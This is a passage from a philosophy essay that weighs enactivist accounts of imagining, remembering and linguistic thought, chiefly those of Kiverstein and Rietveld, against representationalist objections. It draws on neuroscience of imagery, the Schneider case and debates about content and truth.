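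Robertson (*In Defence of Radically Enactive Imagination*, 2022) defends Hutto and Myin by arguing that Roelofs underestimates the resources radical enactivists have for describing basic imagining. Kiverstein and Rietveld can also draw on their idea of grip. A woman rotating a shape in her mind might feel a tension when the image is off and adjust it until the tension eases, much as the diner shifts away from a neighbour.

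That is a plausible description of the rotation task, because she can look back at the drawing in front of her. Shapiro can't look back at the house, so he can only test one memory against another, and memories that fit together may all be wrong. If the easing of tension were the standard, he would have the room right as soon as nothing about it bothered him. But he is trying to remember the room as it was, and Kiverstein and Rietveld still need to explain how a re-enactment can be right or wrong about that without having content.

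### What the brain does in the meantime

Schlicht and Starzak complain that enactivists mostly talk about what the brain does not do. Some enactivists describe the brain as "set up to be set off" by things in the environment, but Schlicht and Starzak reply that something out of sight cannot set off a brain, however that brain is set up. Desert ants search for food along a winding path and then run straight back to a nest they cannot see, and scrub jays store food for later. Roelofs mentions recordings from resting rats in which brain activity seems to run through maze routes the rats had seen but never taken. These examples make it harder to explain every error about absent things by appeal to language.

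Kiverstein and Rietveld describe brain activity as part of a loop that runs through the body and the surroundings, and they say that a perceiver keeps reducing the mismatch between what is happening inside her and what is happening outside. This gives the brain a role in perceiving, but it explains less about how someone pictures a distant house, because the house has no effect on the loop while she pictures it.

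Some philosophers think laboratory work has already settled the question. In *Neural Representations Observed* (2018), Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini argued that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations in the brain, and that representations are therefore as real as neurons. But in *Reply to Inês Hipólito*, Favela and Machery discuss their finding that neuroscientists and psychologists seem uncertain about which brain activity counts as representing something. If so, a researcher's report of observing a representation may depend on how she uses the word.

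The most detailed recent evidence on imagery comes from Wadia and colleagues' *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects* (2026). They recorded 714 single neurons in the ventral temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, in 16 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. According to the Simons Foundation's *Seeing and imagining are handled by the same brain cells* (2026), the patients looked at 500 pictures of things such as animals, planes and musical instruments. Of the 714 neurons, 456 responded selectively to some categories of picture.

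To find out what these neurons were responding to, Wadia and colleagues used an artificial neural network to describe each picture by 50 numbers, which capture its visual features (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026, *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*). If *x* is the list of numbers for a picture and *a* is a list of weights for one neuron, the neuron's response rises in proportion to *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ + … + *a*₅₀*x*₅₀. Such a neuron has a preferred direction among the features and responds more strongly to objects further along it. About 80 per cent of the selective neurons (367 of 456) fitted this pattern.

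Six of the patients then imagined some of the objects they had seen. In this part of the study, 43 of the 107 neurons that fitted the pattern became active again, and they responded along the same preferred directions as before. Wadia and colleagues could use this activity to reconstruct what a patient was imagining. When they picked the wrong object, it was usually a similar one, such as a pot instead of a teacup. They could also easily tell from the recordings whether a patient was seeing or imagining an object.

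These results support the idea that picturing something re-enacts part of seeing it. Wadia says in Caltech's *Imagine That* (2026) that imagining puts the visual system back into the state it was in when the person first looked at the object. The results give no particular support to the claim that people re-enact states of action readiness. The neurons responded to visual features of a saxophone, such as its shape, and the study did not test whether they also prepared anyone to pick it up. The two claims are still compatible, since shape matters for grasping.

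Wadia and colleagues conclude that the brain contains a generative model, a process that can produce a detailed image from a general idea such as "flower". Their evidence partly meets Haugeland's conditions for representation. The activity occurs when no saxophone is in view, and it belongs to a general scheme, because the same few features can describe a vast number of objects. But Haugeland also required that a stand-in guide behaviour, and the patients only had to imagine things when asked. The pot also doesn't show that the brain misrepresented a teacup, because it was the researchers who misread the activity. A study in which people misremembered an object and then acted on the altered pattern would bear more directly on the dispute.

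The study also doesn't explain how the right pattern of activity starts. Fleming and Dijkstra point out that signals from the eyes ultimately cause the activity in seeing, while in imagining, an instruction alone is enough to bring back a precise visual code. Anti-representationalists need to explain this as much as representationalists do.

### Imagining as competition between possible actions

*Imagination, ecologized and enacted* (2024) gives a more definite account of what the brain contributes, and starts with cases closer to action. In one example, from the philosopher Tom McClelland, a hiker wants to cross a stream on stepping stones. If the stones are close together, he simply walks across. If the route is tricky, he stops and goes over it in his mind. McClelland thinks the tricky route affords a separate mental act of rehearsal. The 2024 paper instead traces both responses to the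 same stones. On the tricky route, the stones still invite the hiker to step, but he could fall into the water between them, so his tendencies to step and to avoid falling hold each other back.

A neuron fires only when enough input has built up, which can take hundreds of stimulations. Many patterns of activity can therefore push for or against a step before the hiker moves. Earlier experiences have strengthened some of the connections between his neurons, so a bad fall last summer makes the danger of slipping count for more now. On this account, the patterns compete whether or not he notices, and he is imagining when he becomes aware of the competition.

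The past can thus influence what someone does without any inner description of it. The paper makes the same point about hamsters that keep to a daily cycle of sleeping and waking under constant light. The psychologist Roger Shepard thought they had internalised the period of the earth's rotation. The paper instead attributes their behaviour to traces of earlier cycles, such as hormonal rhythms and strengthened connections between eating and sleeping, none of which has to represent the earth.

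Unlike someone with a stream to cross, however, Shapiro is not held up between two actions, and whether the poster hung over the bed or the desk makes no difference to what he does next. The paper's explanation of more deliberate imagining also concedes a good deal to representationalists. It compares the traces of past experience to tree rings, which do not represent the tree's age until someone uses them to work it out. A cook who has just brushed her teeth cannot taste her pumpkin dish properly, so she relies on traces of earlier meals to imagine how it would taste with cinnamon. According to the paper, once she is aware of these traces, she is using them as representations.

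If that is right, Shapiro is using representations too, because he pictures his house consciously and on purpose. Kiverstein and Rietveld could accept that his childhood left traces in his brain, and even that these traces shape what he pictures. But they would still have to explain how he can use the traces to tell his readers what hung on his bedroom wall without treating them as stand-ins for the wall.

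## Abstract thought and language

Several of the explanations so far rely on language. The woman saving for a house reminds herself of that goal in words, and if Hutto and Myin are right, Shapiro's mistake about his bedroom walls lies in what he says about them. If thinking in words requires internal representations, planning and remembering will often require them too.

In 2018 Kiverstein and Rietveld discussed abstract thought in a single paragraph. They proposed that children learn abstract similarities by talking with adults, who train them in the established ways of using words. The Pope's ring and robes look nothing alike, but adults describe both as his, and a child can learn to do the same.

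A representationalist will ask how the child applies what she has learned to a new case. Suppose someone gives the Pope a bicycle, and the child calls it his although she has never heard anyone else do so. Clark and Toribio would say that she must first have grouped the bicycle with the Pope's ring under one inner representation. Kiverstein and Rietveld can answer that owning things is a set of practices, such as giving, buying and asking permission, which she learned along with the words. This explains how the bicycle can count as the Pope's without looking like his other things. It does not explain what changed in the child when she learned the practices and the words, and a representationalist will say that she acquired a concept.

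### Gibson on words

Kiverstein and Rietveld (2020), in *Scaling-up skilled intentionality to linguistic thought*, develop the proposal from Gibson's 1966 remark that language is as material as anything else people perceive, because every symbol has to exist as sound, light or physical contact. People make one another aware of things outside their immediate surroundings by speaking, writing and painting. Gibson called this second-hand perception.

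But Gibson also thought that words carry information differently from light. Physical laws connect the light reaching someone's eyes with the surface that reflected it, whereas only social convention connects the word "bus" with buses. Kiverstein and Rietveld object that this distinction separates the sound of an utterance from the thought it expresses, so that a convention has to join them again. They also object that it suggests the physical environment is more real than social life, as if humans had added social life later. They argue instead that social practices and the material environment take shape together. People build chairs to suit their habits of eating and working, and the chairs help to keep those habits going.

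Language is still conventional, even though chairs and habits may well develop together. Dutch speakers call a chair a "stoel", and nothing about chairs makes one word more suitable than the other. Kiverstein and Rietveld need only the weaker claim that people can respond to a conventional sign as directly as to a natural one. General ecological information already allows for this. When someone shouts "Run, the bus is coming!", a bus is probably coming, just as there is probably coffee in the thermos.

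### How a thought takes shape in speech

The central claim of the 2020 paper comes from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people accomplish their thoughts in speaking, much as musicians perform music by playing. On this view, someone about to speak has at most an inarticulate feeling, not a complete thought that she then puts into words.

Kiverstein and Rietveld illustrate this with a geometry lesson. A teacher points to a figure and calls it a triangle. Her pointing leaves open whether she means its shape, size or colour, so the children have to learn to tell these apart and to contrast triangles with squares and circles. They also have to see the point of geometry, in which a tiny red triangle and a huge white one count as the same shape. A child who has learned this can look at the end of a roof and say it is a triangle. In saying so, she is thinking of it as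 a triangle, and she need not have had the thought in some other form first.

The lesson shows that understanding a word takes far more than matching a sound with an idea, but something definite may still come before the word. A toddler can push triangular blocks through a triangular hole before he can name the shape, and Gibson wrote that words express distinctions a child is already "coming to achieve in perceiving". Kiverstein and Rietveld take him to mean the understanding that adults pass on to the child, and they admit that this reading goes beyond what he wrote.

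Merleau-Ponty distinguished "spoken speech", the established phrases that people use every day, from "speaking speech", which uses words to say something new, as poets do. He tended to treat speaking speech as the original kind. Kiverstein and Rietveld follow the philosopher Thomas Baldwin in holding that each depends on the other. Someone must have been the first to speak of the foot of a chair, and listeners could understand her only because they already knew how to talk about feet and chairs. Many of the thoughts a person expresses were therefore shared by other speakers long before she had them. This is one reason Kiverstein and Rietveld do not look for linguistic thought inside the individual speaker.

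### Talk and what seems worth doing

An enlanguaged affordance is a possibility for action that practices of speaking and writing have helped to shape. Kiverstein and Rietveld think that all the affordances people respond to are enlanguaged. When an architect looks at a door and says "too low", he singles out its height as something to change, and his colleagues can then respond to it too.

In another of their examples, two friends are out cycling when one mentions yesterday's plan to ride to the forest at the weekend. The remark changes the field of affordances for both of them, although the road is the same. A worn tyre that would have lasted the ride home now needs replacing, and an invitation to lunch on Saturday has become less attractive. Architects use talk in this way over longer periods, to fit their current studio work to an installation they will build next year. If a remark is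 too ambiguous, the work falters because the others cannot tell how to fit what they are doing to the installation.

Kiverstein and Rietveld use such cases to explain how people think about what is absent. The forest is miles away, but the other rider can hear the friend's remark and respond to it as the man at the office responded to his watch. People think about abstract things through practices such as geometry, in which they have learned to treat very different figures alike. They can also talk about what does not exist. In 2015 Kiverstein and Rietveld gave the example of chatting about the brother of their friend Christian, who has no brother. They argued that the speakers are responding to the practice of naming and discussing people, which is part of their environment.

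This explanation works better for the friend who hears about the forest than for the friend who brings it up, since nobody had mentioned the forest to her that day. Kiverstein and Rietveld can say that the previous day's conversation left her ready to speak of it, and that she thought of it in the act of speaking. But until she speaks, only this readiness connects her with the forest. As with the macaques, the question is whether such a lasting readiness stands in for the absent thing.

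### The case of Schneider

Kiverstein and Rietveld argue that speech works only when it is joined to a speaker's other bodily skills. Their main evidence is Merleau-Ponty's discussion of Johann Schneider, a German soldier wounded in the head in 1915. The neurologist Kurt Goldstein and the psychologist Adhémar Gelb studied him for years. Schneider's vocabulary and grammar seemed intact, and he could do his job making wallets, but he hardly spoke unless someone questioned him, and he could hold a conversation only by following a plan. He understood "the foot of the chair" only after finding some feature that chairs and bodies share. Other patients had the opposite problem. They could use colour words when something in their lives depended on it, but in a test they just repeated them blankly. Kiverstein and Rietveld conclude that in both cases language had become disconnected from the rest of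 the patient's life.

Frisch (2015) describes an observation that fits this well in *Die Suche der Neuropsychologie nach sich selbst*. Schneider was at a loss when an examiner asked him for a "military greeting", but he responded at once when the examiner used a different German word for a salute, one that Schneider connected with his own experience. He also could not bring himself to say sentences that were nonsensical or contrary to fact.

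Later neuropsychologists have doubted much of what Goldstein and Gelb reported about Schneider. *Patient Schn* (Marotta and Behrmann, 2004) reviews the doubts about his eyesight. Goldstein and Gelb had claimed that he saw only patches of colour and recognised shapes by tracing them with his head or hand. Jung, who examined him decades later, found that he recognised most objects and seemed to start tracing only when psychologists tested him. Bay found that his head movements did not match the letters he was reading. Goldenberg has since argued that Goldstein and Gelb embellished the case to suit their theory, and that Schneider learned to be an ideal patient.

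Marotta and Behrmann are less dismissive. They find convincing evidence of substantial brain damage and point out that other patients have traced shapes in a similar way. They suggest that Schneider had integrative agnosia, a condition in which people see the parts of an object but cannot combine them into a whole.

This defence concerns Schneider's eyesight, whereas Kiverstein and Rietveld rely on his speech and do not mention the dispute. According to Frisch, critics came to question Schneider's credibility and even the integrity of Goldstein and Gelb, which casts doubt on their other observations too. Even if all of those observations were accurate, Schneider had so many problems, such as being unable to tell which of two numbers was larger without counting, that it would be hard to say what caused his trouble with conversation. The case illustrates the claim about speech and bodily skill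 but is weak evidence for it.

### Silent thoughts and missing words

Kiverstein and Rietveld, following the philosopher Komarine Romdenh-Romluc, argue that the thoughts people keep to themselves are imagined acts of speaking, which people tend to hear in their own voice. On this account, a private thought takes shape in the imagined speaking just as it would in speaking aloud. This is their reply to the objection that private thoughts seem to show that thinking does not need speech.

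The reply extends the idea that picturing something is pretending to perceive it. But a person can run through a song in her head in a language she does not know, imagining the words without thinking what they mean. Kiverstein and Rietveld therefore have to require that a silent thinker has mastered the practices in which her words have a use, as they already do for someone who speaks aloud.

A harder objection is that people often know what they want to say before they find the words. Kiverstein and Rietveld mention searching for the right word in a formal letter, and describe what comes before it as an inchoate feeling. This is plausible for the letter, since a woman who tries "sorry" and then "regret" may discover how much blame she is accepting only by choosing between them. Her unease with "sorry" can guide her, as discomfort guided the diner at the crowded table.

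Their other example, trying to recall an acquaintance's name, is less helpful to them. The woman who has forgotten the name knows exactly whom she means. Slips of the tongue raise the same difficulty. Someone who says "Tuesday" and immediately corrects it to "Thursday" never meant Tuesday, so what she meant cannot have depended only on what she said. Kiverstein and Rietveld could answer that she was already prepared to turn up on Thursday, and that the wrong word clashed with this readiness. They would then avoid putting a finished sentence in her head, but they would concede that before she spoke she was in a state definite enough to pick out one day of the week.

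### Reasoning without much language

Some evidence suggests that people can reason when they have lost much of their language. *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness* (2025) reports a brain-imaging study in which people read pairs of sentences, some of which led them to infer a cause. The brain's language network responded more strongly to the pairs with no causal connection, perhaps because these were harder to understand. The paper also cites earlier work in which patients with agrammatic aphasia, a disorder that disrupts grammar, could still make causal inferences about pictures. It concludes that the language system is unlikely to support causal inference by itself, and that during reading this system works with networks that process meaning.

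*Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* (2025), a brain-imaging study of native signers, supports the opposite view, that language is crucial to logical reasoning. According to the paper, a test with pictures may still involve language, since putting pictures in order requires constructing a story. The paper also describes the neuroscientific evidence on language and thought as inconclusive.

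Neither study was aimed at Kiverstein and Rietveld, whose paper concerns only linguistic thought, meaning thoughts people express in speech or writing. They do not claim that all thinking takes place in words, so a patient who reasons about pictures is no counterexample. They could add that decades of talking before her illness had already shaped what she notices in a picture. Still, if she can work out an unseen cause with little grammar, their account of speaking does not explain how she does it. They would have to explain it as they explain planning or remembering, and those explanations have difficulties of their own.

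### Understanding a new sentence

Anyone who understands "the tortoise bit the dentist" also understands "the dentist bit the tortoise", probably without having seen either sentence before. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this symmetry systematicity. He explained it by proposing a language of thought, an inner system of symbols that people combine according to rules.

*Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) separates the activity of thinking from what people think, which offers a way to resist Fodor's conclusion. Biting is a relation that can hold in either direction, and this is a fact about what the two sentences mean, regardless of what goes on in anyone's head. But a representationalist will still want to know why people's abilities follow that structure so reliably.

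Kiverstein and Rietveld say little about this. They hold that a word gets its meaning from a whole "language game", Wittgenstein's term for the use of words together with the activities they belong to. In his example, a builder calls out "slab" or "block" to an assistant, and the words work because the job requires those materials. This account fits one-word orders better than a sentence about a tortoise biting a dentist, which belongs to no familiar activity. Kiverstein and Rietveld could say that people learn patterns for describing who did what to whom, and extend them to new cases as they do in creative speech. But a listener would then be combining familiar words in a familiar pattern, and Kiverstein and Rietveld do not explain how she could do that without representing them.

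### Where truth and falsity come in

Kiverstein and Rietveld accept that true or false assertions, such as a witness's testimony, have content, but they deny that mental representations carry it. Hutto and Myin agree, but add that the content that comes with language makes human minds different in kind from other minds.

In *A twofold tale of one mind*, Myin and van den Herik (2020) say that a statement has content because it specifies how things are and can be wrong about that. Wet soil is a sign of rain, but it does not specify that it is raining. They say the same of the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which differ for leopards, eagles and snakes. A call succeeds if the monkeys escape, but monkeys cannot ask whether it was correct, as people can about anything anyone says. People correct one another, defend their statements and change their minds, and Myin and van den Herik argue that this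 ability to talk about talking makes content possible.

Kiverstein and Rietveld also hold that content belongs to an activity in its context. A designer who doodles absent-mindedly is not right or wrong about anything. But if someone asks her what an Eames lounge chair looks like and she draws a different chair, she has made a mistake. Kiverstein and Rietveld think the drawing is a mistake because of the request and the practices that give it its point, and they see no need for an extra component in her brain to explain this.

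Moyal-Sharrock (2019), in *From Deed to Word*, rejects the difference in kind that Hutto and Myin see between thought with and without symbols. Following Wittgenstein, she treats language as an extension of action. A baby's arms go up when its mother lifts it. Later the baby raises them to ask to be lifted, and later still it says "up" in place of the gesture. She also thinks that animals can misrepresent, as when small male crickets produce calls that signal a larger body. In her view, Hutto and Myin have joined the representationalists by making symbols the dividing line, even though the representations they accept are outside the head.

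Myin and van den Herik reply that small steps can lead to something different in kind. People can use stone to build a house or a cathedral, and a cathedral makes new activities possible. This answers the charge about continuity. They also argue that a cricket's call may mislead a female, but crickets have no practice of checking calls for truth. This argument depends more on how one defines content, since Moyal-Sharrock counts deceptive signals as having content, while Myin and van den Herik do not.

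Kiverstein and Rietveld had already objected in 2015 to dividing the mind's directedness into two forms. They treated telling the truth as one skilled practice among many in the human form of life, and asked how practices shared between people could put content in a person's head. Myin and van den Herik in effect answer that shared practices don't do this, so the two sides agree on the main point. Strict continuity still allows a new kind of achievement, as long as it doesn't depend on a new representational mechanism.

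Kiverstein and Rietveld also have to explain how a whole community can be wrong. Haugeland argued that a community's agreement can settle whether someone has followed a social rule properly, but not whether a statement is true. For example, the nineteenth-century astronomer Le Verrier proposed a planet between Mercury and the Sun, but agreement among astronomers could not have made it exist. Kiverstein and Rietveld reply that practices such as astronomy include the material world as well as the people in it, so observations can show that everyone is mistaken. This is a reasonable account of how the truth of public statements depends on the world.

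Silent judgements are harder for Kiverstein and Rietveld's position to explain. Suppose Shapiro thinks to himself that his bedroom walls were blue, and tells nobody. According to their account of private thought, he is imagining saying so. They argued that picturing has no content because perceiving has none. But an assertion does have content, so that argument gives no reason to think that a re-enacted assertion lacks it. Shapiro's silent judgement is also false.

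Kiverstein and Rietveld can reply, as Myin and van den Herik would, that judging is something Shapiro does, and that it counts as judging because of his long history of talking with other people. No state in his brain has to stand in for the wall. This position is consistent if the distinction between a person's activity and an inner state is sound. But it means Shapiro can sit silently on his own and be wrong about a wall that is not there, and most representationalists will think this is what they were trying to explain.
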